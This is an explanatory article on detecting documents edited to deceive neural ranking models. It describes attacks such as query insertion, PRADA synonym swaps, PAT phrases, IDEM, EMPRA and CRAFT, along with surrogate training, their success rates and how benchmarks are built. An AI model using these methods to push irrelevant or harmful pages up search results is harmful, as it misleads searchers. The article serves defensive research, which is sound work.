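# Detecting documents manipulated to deceive neural ranking models

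## Neural ranking models and the job of a detector

A neural ranking model is a neural network that scores how relevant a document is to a search query, so that a search system can order its results. Small edits to a document can raise its score without making it more useful to the person searching. A document written or edited to rank higher than its relevance warrants is an adversarial document, and the model it is meant to deceive is the victim model. A detector is a program designed to identify adversarial documents before the victim model ranks them.

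Research on the attacks is only a few years old, and research on detection is newer. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) presents its benchmark of manipulated passages as the first investigation of defences, although several attacks had already been published.

### The two-stage pipeline

Running a large neural network on every document for every query would take far too long. Search systems therefore first use a fast search to pick a small set of candidates, then use the network to re-order only those.

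Detection experiments usually use BM25 for the first search, which scores a document by the query words it contains. Each repeat of a query word adds a little less than the one before, rare words count more than common ones, and longer documents score lower for the same matches. Because BM25 matches words rather than meanings, a page about heart attacks scores zero for the query "myocardial infarction" unless it contains one of those words. Chen and colleagues ran BM25 over MS MARCO, a public collection of about 8.8 million short web passages with search queries attached, and kept up to 1,000 candidates per query.

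The second stage is typically a cross-encoder. It takes the query and document as one text, joined by a separator, so every word of the query can affect how the network represents every word of the document. A final layer turns the result into a single number, the relevance score s(q,d) for query q and document d. A dual-encoder converts the query and document into vectors separately, then compares the vectors. This is faster but less precise, so *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), assigns dual-encoders to the first search and cross-encoders to the re-ranking.

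### What counts as a ranking attack

Write d′ for the edited version of d. The edit is a ranking attack on query q when two conditions hold:

s(q,d′) > s(q,d) and Sim(d,d′) ≥ ε

Here Sim measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, and ε is the lowest similarity that still counts as the same meaning. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes Sim by turning both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder and taking the cosine of the angle between them. It also states the first condition in ranks instead of scores, which can matter because a higher score doesn't always mean a higher rank. Suppose a passage scores 0.42 at rank 60 while the passage above it scores 0.47. An edit that lifts the lower passage to 0.45 leaves it at rank 60, so a user would notice no change. For their benchmark, Chen and colleagues kept only edited passages that ranked above their originals.

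The similarity condition makes detection hard because the attacker has to keep most of the original text, so the traces of the edit sit among many ordinary words. Without this condition, an attacker could replace the whole page with a good answer to the query.

Neither condition involves relevance, though. The definition assumes that if a document's meaning has barely changed, its relevance has barely changed, so a higher score is undeserved. This is reasonable for the usual test data. Wu and colleagues point out that each MS MARCO query has only one relevant document, so a randomly chosen target is almost certainly irrelevant both before and after the edit. The assumption is less reliable on the open web.

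### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can calculate which wording changes would raise the score. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Wu and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees each candidate's relevance score, and decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the order of the top results, as users of real search engines do.

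A black-box attacker who sees only the order of results can still train a surrogate of the victim model. The attacker sends the victim many queries, treats each higher-placed result as more relevant than the ones below it, and trains the surrogate on those comparisons. In *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), the surrogate and the victim shared 77.2% of their top ten results. Edits that raise a document's score on the surrogate often raise it on the victim too. The paper's attack improved the rank of nearly 98% of passages that started between 995 and 1,000, and brought nearly 40% of them into the top hundred.

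They did assume that the attacker might have a small sample of the victim's training data, which an outsider may not have. Even so, an operator should not rely on keeping a model's parameters secret as the defence.

### From keyword stuffing to learned scores

People have manipulated search rankings for as long as rankings have been worth money. The older techniques are term spamming, which means loading a page's body, title or hidden descriptive tags with words that people search for, and link spamming, which means building links that make a page look important. Wu and colleagues list several kinds of term spamming, including repeating query words and "stitching", which means joining sentences from other pages. Adding query words works against a ranking formula that counts words, but it also leaves an obvious trace in the word counts. Online Spam Detection (OSD), a system by Zhou and Pei,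 uses that trace to score pages.

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, keyword stuffing can still have a significant effect on neural rankers, but it is no longer much of a threat, mainly because it is so easy to spot. Newer attacks are designed to have the same effect without being noticed. They replace a few words with synonyms or insert a short, fairly fluent phrase.

Training adjusts a neural ranking model until relevant passages score above irrelevant ones on a large set of labelled examples. This doesn't force the score to depend on relevance itself. The score may depend on anything that accompanied relevance in the training passages, such as particular words or an opening sentence that echoes the question. The model ranks ordinary pages well because these cues and relevance occur together, but an attacker can raise the score of an irrelevant page by adding the cues. The training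 set holds few if any pages written to exploit the model, so training has had little chance to correct the error.

Wu and colleagues observed that only some of the words in a given document strongly influenced the surrogate's score, which is consistent with this account. Image classifiers have the same weakness. In the standard example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes no human can see.

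### Manipulation and ordinary optimisation

Editing pages to rank higher is called search engine optimisation, and it is often legitimate. It is "white-hat" when it improves a page within the search engine's rules and "black-hat" when it exploits loopholes. The formal definition above does not separate the two. For example, a furniture shop that changes "settee" to "sofa" because its customers type "sofa" meets both conditions, since the edit keeps the meaning and raises the score. But the page was already relevant to that query, and the edit corrected a score that was too low.

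Search engines define spam by its purpose. Google used to define it as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems in order to rank highly. On 15 May 2026, Google updated its policy to also cover attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" in its search. Gizmodo noted that the earlier sentence had not mentioned AI, and PPC Land (2026) stressed that the update applied existing rules and introduced no new ones.

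A text classifier cannot measure a document's purpose. For example, a company that sells accounting software might publish a list of the ten best accounting programs with its own product at the top. The list answers the query, the prose is clean, and every statement may be true, but it is also an advertisement presented as neutral advice. Such lists are common enough to have drawn a response. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that Google's generated summaries now cite them much less often. A detector that looks for damaged wording would find nothing wrong with the list, and whether to demote the page depends on its source.

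Detectors can also easily flag pages that haven't been manipulated. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on pages optimised for generative search, in which AI systems retrieve web pages and write an answer from them. One commercial detector of AI-written text did well overall, but its false-positive rate on unoptimised pages differed by 77 percentage points between AI-written and human-written pages, so it was probably largely detecting whether an AI or a person had written the page.

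### Manipulation of live search in 2026

Manipulation of live systems is well documented, but not the kind that researchers study in the laboratory. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor. Starting from the accounts that published them, they found a network of 1,985 accounts on three Chinese content platforms, with 466,357 articles that they inferred to be paid promotion. They then put shoppers' questions to nine AI search assistants. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it.

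The effect on the answers is less certain. In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%, but how often they named a client was unrelated to how many articles the network had published for it. The network relies on quantity and coordination. Each article reads like an ordinary one, and Tang and colleagues conclude that defences which look only at content are insufficient against the network. Montti (2026) reported in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* that Google widened its spam guidelines in October 2026 to cover a new category of spam in user-generated content.

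Chu and colleagues estimated from the text of 10,095 pages in real search results that 8.90% had been optimised for generative search. False alarms could account for a good part of that figure, because even their best detector wrongly flagged more than one in ten unoptimised pages of one authorship type in their test set. Also, not all optimised pages are manipulative.

Researchers have also attacked production systems. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments that biased the answers of Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The attacks manipulated the language model that writes the answer, not a re-ranker.

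Experiments have demonstrated these ranking attacks, but none of these sources reports a page in a live search index whose synonyms or inserted phrases someone had computed to raise a neural ranker's score. This doesn't show that such pages are absent, because none of the studies set out to find them and a successful one would be designed to look ordinary.

### Where the detector sits

Chen and colleagues place the detector between the first search and the re-ranking. BM25 returns its candidates, the detector gives each one a suspicion score and discards those that look adversarial, and the cross-encoder orders the rest. The detector therefore has to examine at most 1,000 documents per query instead of millions, and an adversarial document that it catches never reaches the model it was built to mislead. However, the cross-encoder cannot bring back a relevant page that the detector removed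 by mistake.

An edited page on the web would have to get through the first search before it could mislead the second stage, and swapping a query word for a synonym might lower its BM25 score enough to drop it from the candidates. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues skip this step and put the edited passage in the original's place. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) raises the same objection to tests of generative search optimisation, which often assume that the edited document stays among the candidates. Laboratory success rates may therefore overstate what an attacker would achieve against a whole pipeline.

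### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores nine documents, where a higher score means a more suspicious document. The four adversarial ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five originals get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

The detector flags any document that scores above a set threshold. It flags four of the nine documents at a threshold of 0.5 and two at 0.75.

The detection rate is the share of adversarial documents that the detector flags. The detector flags three of four (75%) at a threshold of 0.5 and two of four (50%) at 0.75.

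The false-positive rate is the share of original documents that the detector flags by mistake. It is 20% (one of five) at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.75.

Accuracy is the share of all documents that the detector classifies correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, it correctly classifies three adversarial documents and four originals, which is seven of nine, or 78%. At 0.75, it correctly classifies two adversarial documents and five originals, so its accuracy is still 78%.

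Two very different detectors can have the same accuracy, and accuracy also depends on the mix of documents. In Chu and colleagues' test set, 602 of 962 pages were optimised, so flagging every page would have been 62.6% accurate. Chen and colleagues pair each adversarial document with its original, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and they report results for the two groups separately.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial document gets a higher score than a random original. The nine documents form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the adversarial document scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that originals tend to score higher than adversarial documents.

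These measures apply to point-wise detection, which classifies each document separately. List-wise detection filters a query's whole candidate list, and the resulting ranking is usually scored by mean reciprocal rank, or MRR@10. Each query's score is one divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or zero if the top ten contain none, and MRR@10 is the average over all queries. If the first relevant documents for three queries are at ranks 1, 4 and 15, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

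A detector that removes a relevant document can lower the measure more than the attack does. If an adversarial document pushes a query's only relevant document from first place to second, the query's value falls from 1 to 0.5. A detector that removes the adversarial document restores the value to 1, but one that removes the relevant document reduces it to 0.

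## Collecting manipulated documents to test a detector

All of these measures need documents labelled as adversarial or original. To get them, researchers took ordinary passages, ran published attacks on them and kept both versions. A detector's results on such a collection depend heavily on which attacks were used, because each kind leaves a different trace in the text.

### Adding the query

The simplest attack copies the query to the start of the passage. Liu and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own attack, PAT. One of their victim models was MiniLM, a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, which most later studies also attack. They took 100 queries from TREC DL 2019, a public evaluation set that uses the MS MARCO passages. For each query, they targeted the five passages that MiniLM ranked lowest out of 1,000. Adding the query raised these passages by 944.7 places on average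 and put 89.8% of them in the top hundred.

There is a small doubt about that figure. Liu and colleagues print the same six results for this attack on another model, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. But the size of the effect is not in doubt. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, ran the same test on MiniLM with 1,000 other queries and measured an average gain of 955.1 places. (Their paper introduced an attack called IDEM. It is separate from the benchmark paper that the same group published that year.)

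Pasting the question above a passage ranked 998th doesn't make the passage answer it, so a gain of more than 900 places is strong evidence that MiniLM's score depends on resemblance to the query as well as on relevance.

The traces of this attack are query words that have little relevance to the rest of the text and an opening line unrelated to what follows. The grammar is fine. Liu and colleagues asked three doctoral students to rate 50 samples from each attack. The students gave the added queries 4.78 out of 5 for fluency but judged the whole passage normal only 10% of the time.

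### Replacing words with synonyms

PRADA, the attack by Wu and colleagues, replaces some of the words that most influence a passage's score with words of similar meaning, without adding text to the passage. In the IDEM paper's tests, Chen and colleagues let it change at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Replacing words with synonyms leaves the length and order of the text the same, and the query's own words need not appear, so a keyword count detects little. However, some of the new wording doesn't quite fit. For example, "charge" and "price" are synonyms in a sentence about a hotel bill, but replacing "charge" with "price" in a sentence about a phone could give "the price lasts two days". Chen and colleagues ran 100 documents from each attack through Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, which found 5.51 errors per document after PRADA, compared with 1.80 in the originals. The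 substitutions also make the text harder for a language model to predict. Average perplexity rose from 37.3 to 94.4 for target documents that started between ranks 51 and 100.

Despite this damage, the attacker gains very little. PRADA raised the five lowest passages by 65.2 places on average and brought only one in a thousand into the top fifty. For targets that started between ranks 51 and 100, the average gain was 23.2 places. PRADA still belongs in a test set, because a detector that only looks for an added phrase or sentence would miss it.

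### A short phrase at the start

PAT puts a short generated phrase (six words in Liu and colleagues' experiments) in front of the passage. It chooses the words with the help of a surrogate of the victim model and uses two constraints to disguise the phrase. The fluency constraint favours phrases to which a language model assigns high probability, and the coherence constraint favours those that could plausibly appear next to the passage.

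In one example of the trace PAT leaves, the query was "what type of eruption does pavolf have", and the target was a passage at rank 998 about the French and Indian War and the Stamp Act. With neither constraint, PAT added "this type known protovolf" and the passage rose to rank 14. With both, it added "is known as torvolf" and the passage rose to rank 65. Both additions are meaningless sentence fragments containing an invented word that resembles "pavolf".

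Liu and colleagues also removed each constraint separately, which shows how much concealment weakened the attack. The table gives their results for phrases built using a surrogate model and tested on MiniLM, with the students' judgements in the last column.

| Edit | Average gain in places | In the top 20 | In the top 100 | Judged normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query added | 944.7 | 68.4% | 89.8% | 10% |
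| PAT, neither constraint | 557.1 | 17.2% | 33.4% | 12% |
| PAT, coherence only | 471.4 | 4.8% | 20.4% | 14% |
| PAT, fluency only | 569.1 | 11.0% | 29.4% | 14% |
| PAT, both constraints | 373.4 | 4.6% | 15.2% | 70% |

Disguising the phrase reduced PAT's average gain by a third and the number of passages it moved into the top hundred by more than half. Most of the loss came from the coherence constraint, since PAT did as well with the fluency constraint alone as with no constraint. Yet neither constraint alone did much to convince readers, because a phrase looks wrong if it is either garbled or out of place in the passage.

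PAT's headline results, with nearly 98% of targets ranked higher and nearly 40% in the top hundred, are close to its results without constraints. The disguised version, which a detector would have to find, raised the rank of 92.2% of its targets on MiniLM and brought 15.2% into the top hundred.

Brittle-BERT, an older attack, also adds words at the start of a passage, but chooses them only for their effect on the ranking. In the IDEM paper's tests, it raised the lowest-ranked passages by as much as 965.5 places, slightly more than adding the query did, but it also tripled their average perplexity, from 50.5 to 152.5. So in 2022 an attacker had to choose between a large gain in rank and text that looked normal.

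### Connecting sentences

IDEM was designed to avoid that choice. The language model BART writes sentences of at most 12 words that link the subject of the query to that of the passage. The surrogate only helps to pick one of these sentences and decide where to insert it. Nothing pushes BART towards strange words, so the sentence is usually grammatical.

Chen and colleagues report that IDEM, with a good surrogate, raised the lowest passages by 933.0 places on average and brought 79.3% of them into the top fifty. Adding the query raised them only 22 places more. Average perplexity rose slightly, from 50.5 to 54.9, and Grammarly found 2.31 errors per document, compared with 1.80 in the originals. The remaining trace of manipulation is a sentence that contains several of the query's words but very little information.

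They also asked graduate students to pick out the manipulated documents, using 32 documents from each attack and 32 originals. The students judged 78% of the documents from one version of IDEM to be normal, 64% from another, and only 69% of the originals. The sample is small, but it suggests that IDEM's documents were about as believable as ordinary web text, and that careful readers find nearly a third of ordinary web text suspicious. A detector has to handle this same kind of text.

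IDEM can insert its sentence anywhere in the passage, but where it does so depends on the surrogate. Chen and colleagues trained one surrogate on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 MS MARCO queries, another on its rankings for 200 queries, and a third on a separate collection, Natural Questions, without MiniLM's rankings. With the first surrogate, about 84% of the sentences went at the very start of the passage. With the third, 22% did when the target passage was originally ranked between 51 and 100, and 10% did when it was ranked at the bottom. A detector that read only the first sentence would therefore do very well on test data made with the first surrogate and poorly on data made with the third.

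How strong an attack appears also depends on the surrogate. PAT's average gain on the lowest passages fell from 589.1 places with the first surrogate to 221.7 with the second and 92.9 with the third, while IDEM's fell only from 933.0 to 890.7 and 866.2. Two test sets of PAT documents made with different surrogates could therefore differ greatly in how much harm the documents do.

### EMPRA and attacks by large language models

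The newest attacks add longer passages or use much larger models to write them. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi et al., 2026) compares three of them. EMPRA, an earlier attack by Bigdeli and others, moves a numerical representation of the passage's content towards the query and turns the result back into sentences. AttChain has a large language model revise the passage in several steps, so some of the original wording disappears. CRAFT, the paper's new attack, uses a large language model that has learned from successful examples to write a single sentence, and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged.

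These attacks and the older ones were run on MiniLM with the TREC DL 2019 queries, again targeting the five lowest-ranked passages for each query. The stronger of CRAFT's two versions was used.

| Attack | What it changes | Tokens added | Average gain in places | In the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Replaces words | 0.1 | 85.5 | 0.2% |
| PAT | Adds a phrase at the start | 6.5 | 110.1 | 0.5% |
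| IDEM | Adds a short sentence | 11.2 | 842.3 | 54.3% |
| AttChain | Rewrites and adds text | 19.7 | 916.9 | 67.6% |
| EMPRA | Adds sentences | 32.1 | 943.2 | 74.4% |
| CRAFT | Adds one longer sentence | 20.4 | 958.2 | 84.1% |

CRAFT and EMPRA gained about as much as copying the query did in the earlier tests, with almost no loss of quality on the usual measures. On MS MARCO queries, average perplexity was 45.1 for the originals, 42.5 for CRAFT's documents and 40.0 for EMPRA's, so the manipulated documents were slightly more predictable to a language model than the real ones. The average acceptability score was 0.8 for both the originals and CRAFT's documents, but 0.6 for EMPRA's.

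The older attacks may be stronger than they appear in the table. PAT's average gain here is 110.1 places, but Liu and colleagues reported 373.4 with the same ranker and query collection. A weaker surrogate would be enough to explain the gap, given how far PAT's results fell in the IDEM paper. CRAFT may also have had an advantage, because its language model learned from MiniLM's own rankings. Bigdeli and colleagues describe an attacker who no longer needs the victim model after that training, but their printed algorithm still ranks several versions of each passage and keeps the one that rises furthest. Neither problem affects the main finding, because EMPRA came close to CRAFT and also kept its text fluent.

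On MS MARCO queries, CRAFT brought 70.5% of the lowest passages into MiniLM's top fifty. It was less effective against four rankers it had not been trained on. The share was 59.9% and 57.8% for two other cross-encoders, 31.4% for an embedding model, which compares vectors of the query and the passage, and 25.5% for RankZephyr, a large language model that orders passages in groups. These figures are probably conservative, because 125 of the 200 test queries were ones for which Bigdeli and colleagues had earlier failed to produce an addition with a large enough effect.

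The paper gives an example in which the query is "learn how to fill out income tax return" and the target is a passage at rank 72 about tax forms for members of the clergy. IDEM added a repetitive phrase about income tax returns, which moved the passage to rank 60. EMPRA's longer fragments about tax forms moved it to 25, AttChain's additions to 17, and CRAFT's single sentence to 4. All four additions are about tax, like the original passage, so the subjects don't clash as a volcano and the Stamp Act do.

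The main sign left for a detector is how heavily a text emphasizes the query's subject. The sentences in CRAFT's training data contain at least five terms associated with the query but, by design, do not answer it. This is only a weak clue, because many honest web pages also begin by naming a subject several times without saying anything about it. On MS MARCO queries, EMPRA and AttChain added more text than CRAFT did, and Bigdeli and colleagues found that a keyword-spam score flagged their documents more often. AttChain also changes existing words, but a detector would need an earlier copy of the page to see those changes.

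Language models can also write the whole document. *Led to Mislead* covers only edits to existing passages, but in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025), GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, wrote documents intended to push harmful content above helpful content. The paper measures success as the average share of helpful documents that each adversarial document outranks, which is closer to the harm a user would suffer than the number of places gained. Its test of concealment is less convincing because GPT-4o, which wrote the documents, also judged whether they were adversarial.

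A manipulated document written from scratch may have no earlier version to compare it with, so anyone building a test set has to find unmanipulated documents that match it in subject, length and style. If they don't match, a detector can separate the two groups by those differences without learning anything about manipulation.

### The 2023 benchmark

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from the attacks PRADA, PAT and IDEM. They took the queries from MS MARCO, which has about 503,000 training queries and 6,980 development queries. They chose 50,000 training queries at random, dropped one development query that had fewer than 50 candidates, and split the remaining development queries into 3,490 for validation and 3,489 for testing.

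MiniLM then ranked up to 1,000 BM25 candidates for each query. For each attack, Chen and colleagues picked one passage at random from ranks 51 to 1,000, always a different passage for each attack on the same query. They ran the attack and kept only the passages that rose in MiniLM's ranking. These are the pairs that remained:

| Part of the benchmark | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
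| Training | 46,372 | 47,698 | 49,827 | 143,897 |
| Validation | 3,267 | 3,341 | 3,471 | 10,079 |
| Test | 3,255 | 3,338 | 3,472 | 10,065 |

On the training queries, the success rate was 92.7% for PRADA, 95.4% for PAT and 99.7% for IDEM, counting a rise of even one place as a success. Chen and colleagues warn that some documents may not rise when other researchers rank them again, even with the same model, because small differences in hardware can change the scores. They expect most of these failures to come from PRADA, whose gains in score can be tiny. For this reason, they released the texts and their identifiers without scores or ranks.

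### What the design implies

An equal mix of originals and adversarial passages makes accuracy easy to interpret, but adversarial passages are much rarer in a real candidate list. Suppose a detector catches 98% of adversarial passages and wrongly flags 2% of originals. Its accuracy on the benchmark would be 98%. In a list of 1,000 candidates with three adversarial passages, it would flag those three and about 20 originals, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

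Pairing each manipulated passage with its original prevents a detector from succeeding just by learning that manipulated pages tend to be about loans or diet pills. The two versions share a subject, a source and most of their words, so the detector has to identify the edit itself.

Every original in the benchmark is untouched, and every edited passage is an attack. A detector can therefore classify a passage correctly from any sign that software altered it, without determining why. The benchmark has no passages that someone corrected, shortened or reworded for honest reasons, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector would flag those too.

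The originals are also unusual because they all come from rank 51 or below, and almost none of them are relevant to the query. A detector does far more harm by mistakenly removing the one good answer than by removing an irrelevant passage. The pairs contain very few good answers, so a low false-positive rate on them is weak evidence that a detector is safe to use. Because almost all the originals are irrelevant, a classifier that reads the query might also learn to treat relevance as a sign of manipulation, a problem that only appears when the detector filters a full list.

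MS MARCO passages are short. A 12-word sentence added to a 60-word passage makes up a sixth of the final text. Added to a 1,200-word article, it makes up about one percent, and a score averaged over the whole text would hardly change. Chen and colleagues mention the short passages as a limitation of the IDEM experiments. Longer texts are available, since Wu and colleagues also tested PRADA on MS MARCO's full documents.

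The labels also depend on MiniLM, because a passage counts as adversarial only if it rose in MiniLM's ranking, and it might not rise in another model's. When Bigdeli and colleagues tried PRADA's edits on ELECTRA, another cross-encoder, the lowest-ranked MS MARCO passages fell by 1.3 places on average. Keeping only the successes leaves out failed attempts, which a live search engine would also receive. These do little harm, but anyone measuring false positives has to decide whether flagging one is a mistake.

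All three attacks date from 2022 and 2023, and none uses a large language model. PRADA leaves damaged wording, PAT leaves a fragment, and IDEM leaves a short sentence with obvious keywords. A detector that learned to recognise all three traces perfectly could still be unable to recognise a document manipulated with CRAFT.

### What a new test set should add

Newer attacks are the obvious addition, and some of the material already exists. Bigdeli and colleagues say they have made their datasets public. Their Gold set has 10,000 manipulated passages, with ten for each of 1,000 queries, half from ranks 51 to 100 and half from the bottom five. The Diamond set contains 5,580 of these with especially large gains. Both sets would need work before they could test a detector fairly. The same language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the added sentences, so a classifier might learn to recognise its style.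 About 64% of the added sentences in the Gold set are at the very start of the passage. Both sets also use MS MARCO and MiniLM, like the 2023 benchmark, so they don't widen the range of texts or victim models.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a proper successor to the 2023 benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers can extend it with documents from newer attacks. In May 2026, Bigdeli and colleagues were still testing concealment on their own documents with an acceptability classifier and OSD. This suggests that no newer benchmark had become the standard by then, though one may exist.

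A test set also needs control passages, because more attacks alone would not fix the problem with honest edits. The same language model that writes an adversarial sentence could also write an ordinary one, of the same length and in the same position, that is not meant to raise the passage's rank. If a detector flags both equally often, it has learned to detect machine-written text. This is a realistic danger, given how differently a commercial detector treated unoptimised pages written by people and by AI in the GEO-Flag tests. The controls should also include legitimate optimisation, such as a shop changing its wording to match what its customers type.

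The builder should include relevant passages among the originals and report the results for them separately. This takes little work because MS MARCO already marks a relevant passage for most of its queries. The builder should also vary the surrogate, the victim model, the position of the edit and the length of the document, and record all of them for every pair, along with the exact version of the victim model and the rank before and after the edit. Ranks may shift slightly on other machines, but they are needed to distinguish a passage that rose by one place from one that rose by 900.

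Chen and colleagues split their dataset by query, but the same passage can be a candidate for several queries and so appear in both the training and test data. Keeping all versions of a passage on the same side of the split prevents a classifier from being tested on passages it saw in training. At least one whole family of attacks should also stay out of the training data, because detecting new documents from a familiar attack only shows that the detector has learned that attack.

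The number of originals limits how low a false-positive rate a test can establish. If a detector wrongly flags none of n originals, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 originals, that upper limit is 3%, or 30 wrongly removed passages in a list of 1,000. With the 10,065 originals in the benchmark's test set, it is 0.03%, or about one wrongly removed passage in every three such lists.

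## Scoring documents for keyword spam

A spam score based on word counts needs no labelled examples or language model. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the usual choice in research on ranking attacks is term spamicity, which comes from the OSD system. It was designed for whole web pages when search engines mostly matched words, which explains much of how it behaves on short passages and with neural rankers.

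### The formula

*A Spamicity Approach to Web Spam Detection* (Zhou, Pei and Tang, 2008) starts from TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25. TF, or term frequency, is one keyword's share of all the keyword occurrences on the page. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the keyword is by dividing the number of documents in the collection by the number that contain it. Most versions of TF-IDF take the logarithm of that ratio, but this one doesn't, so a word found in one document in 1,000 counts 500 times as much as a word found in every second document. With a logarithm, it would count about ten times as much.

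Multiplying TF by IDF for each keyword and adding up the results gives the page's total. Zhou and colleagues then ask how high the total could have been if the page had the same keywords and the same length. Suppose there are n different keywords and l occurrences altogether. Each keyword has to appear at least once. The total is an average of the IDFs, weighted by how often each word appears, so every spare occurrence adds most if it goes to the rarest keyword. The highest total therefore comes from using the rarest keyword l − n + 1 times and every other keyword once. Spamicity is the ratio of the two totals:

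spamicity(p) = TFIDF(p) / TFIDFmax(p)

Take a page with ten keyword occurrences and three keywords, whose IDFs are 2, 5 and 50. If they appear 4, 3 and 3 times, the total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 17.3. The maximum comes from counts of 1, 1 and 8, which give 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × 50 = 40.7. The page's spamicity is 17.3 / 40.7, or 0.43. Other ways of sharing out the ten occurrences give very different scores:

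| Count of the word with IDF 2 | IDF 5 | IDF 50 | Total | Spamicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 17.3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 40.7 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 9.2 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.17 |

Three of these pages repeat one word eight times, but only the page that repeats the rarest word gets a high score. Repeating the most common word gives the lowest score in the table. This is a problem because the words spammers want to rank for are often common. A page with "loans" in every line could score lower than a legitimate biography that repeats its subject's unusual surname.

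The formula also gives odd results for short texts. If no keyword appears twice, the text has no spare occurrences to move, so its total is already the maximum and its spamicity is 1. A text that uses each of the three keywords once would get the same score as the page with eight copies of the rarest word. Adding a second copy of the most common word would reduce the score from 1 to 0.55. This rarely affects full web pages, which almost always repeat some of their keywords, but it can affect passages of two or three sentences.

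Small choices in the software also change the scores. Taking the logarithm of the IDFs would raise the first page in the table from 0.43 to 0.58 and the last from 0.17 to 0.33. Anyone who reuses a published threshold needs to know which IDF it was based on.

### The test on UK web pages

Zhou and colleagues tested the score on a public collection of British web pages from May 2006. Volunteers had labelled 8,415 of the pages as normal, spam or borderline, and the organisers had added "normal" votes for pages on government, university and similar domains. Zhou and colleagues dropped 176 borderline pages, leaving 8,239, of which 767 were spam. They removed very common words such as "the" and used a search engine's count of the pages containing each keyword to estimate its IDF.

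Most pages with low term spamicity scores were normal, and most with high scores were spam. The score worked best at a threshold of 0.65. Zhou and colleagues don't give figures for its accuracy, but they found that it did worse than a decision tree, a classifier that sorts pages using a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree, trained on ten features of the pages' content, found 83.1% of the spam. Of the pages it flagged, 82.0% were spam, which means roughly 140 false alarms among the 7,472 normal pages. The tree also faced a stricter test, because it was always tested on pages it had not been trained on, while the best spamicity threshold was chosen using the test pages themselves.

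The score's formula assumes that every keyword on a page is equally likely to appear in a query. Its inventors made this assumption because an outsider can't see a search engine's query logs. Before testing the score, they acknowledged that the assumption "may be problematic", since some queries are worth more to a spammer than others. They later blamed it for the score's weaker results.

Their alternative, characteristics-based spamicity, does not use IDF at all. It combines six signs of spam:

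- how often keywords repeat in the body of the page
- how often they repeat in the title
- how often they repeat in the hidden descriptive tags
- how often they repeat in the text of links that point to the page
- what share of the keywords in the body is invisible, for example because the text has the same colour as the background
- how much of the web address consists of keywords

Each sign gets a value between 0 and 1. The score is the square root of the average of their squares, so a page needs several strong signs to score highly. With three signs at 1 and the others at 0, the score is 0.71, below the best threshold of 0.76. With four, it is 0.82. This score beat both term spamicity and the decision tree, although its threshold was also chosen using the test pages. The program had to read an average of 23 pages to score one, including the pages that linked to it, whereas term spamicity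 needed only the page itself and about 131 IDF values.

The better score is of little use for the passages in most ranking experiments. An MS MARCO passage is plain text, without a title, hidden tags, invisible words or incoming links, so a detector can measure only one of the six signs, repetition in the body. This is the number of keyword occurrences divided by the number of different keywords. The ratio avoids one fault of term spamicity, because a text that repeats no keyword gets the lowest possible value.

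### From web pages to passages

Zhou and Pei (2009), in *OSD*, turned the research into a browser plug-in that scored each page as the user opened it. One part calculated term spamicity with the formula above. The other calculated link spamicity, which compares a page's PageRank (a measure of importance based on links) with the highest PageRank that the same number of pages and links could have produced. In the 2008 test, link spamicity was the most effective of the three scores and term spamicity the least.

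Studies of neural rankers use only term spamicity, the weakest of the 2008 scores, which they call OSD and apply to a different kind of text. Liu and colleagues write in the PAT paper that Microsoft's advertising platform, adCenter, had validated the method. The 2009 paper mentions a research contract with adCenter but reports no validation there.

Liu and colleagues used the score to compare PAT with simply adding the query to a passage. They took 50 samples of each and measured how many scored above four thresholds:

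| Threshold | Query added, flagged | PAT, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 28% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 14% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 98% | 86% |

The gap is widest at 0.20, where the score catches four in five of the passages with an added query but only seven of the 50 PAT passages (14%). With so few passages, the true rate for PAT could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%, but the difference between the attacks is far too large to be chance. PAT's short phrase usually doesn't contain the whole query, so it changes the word counts less.

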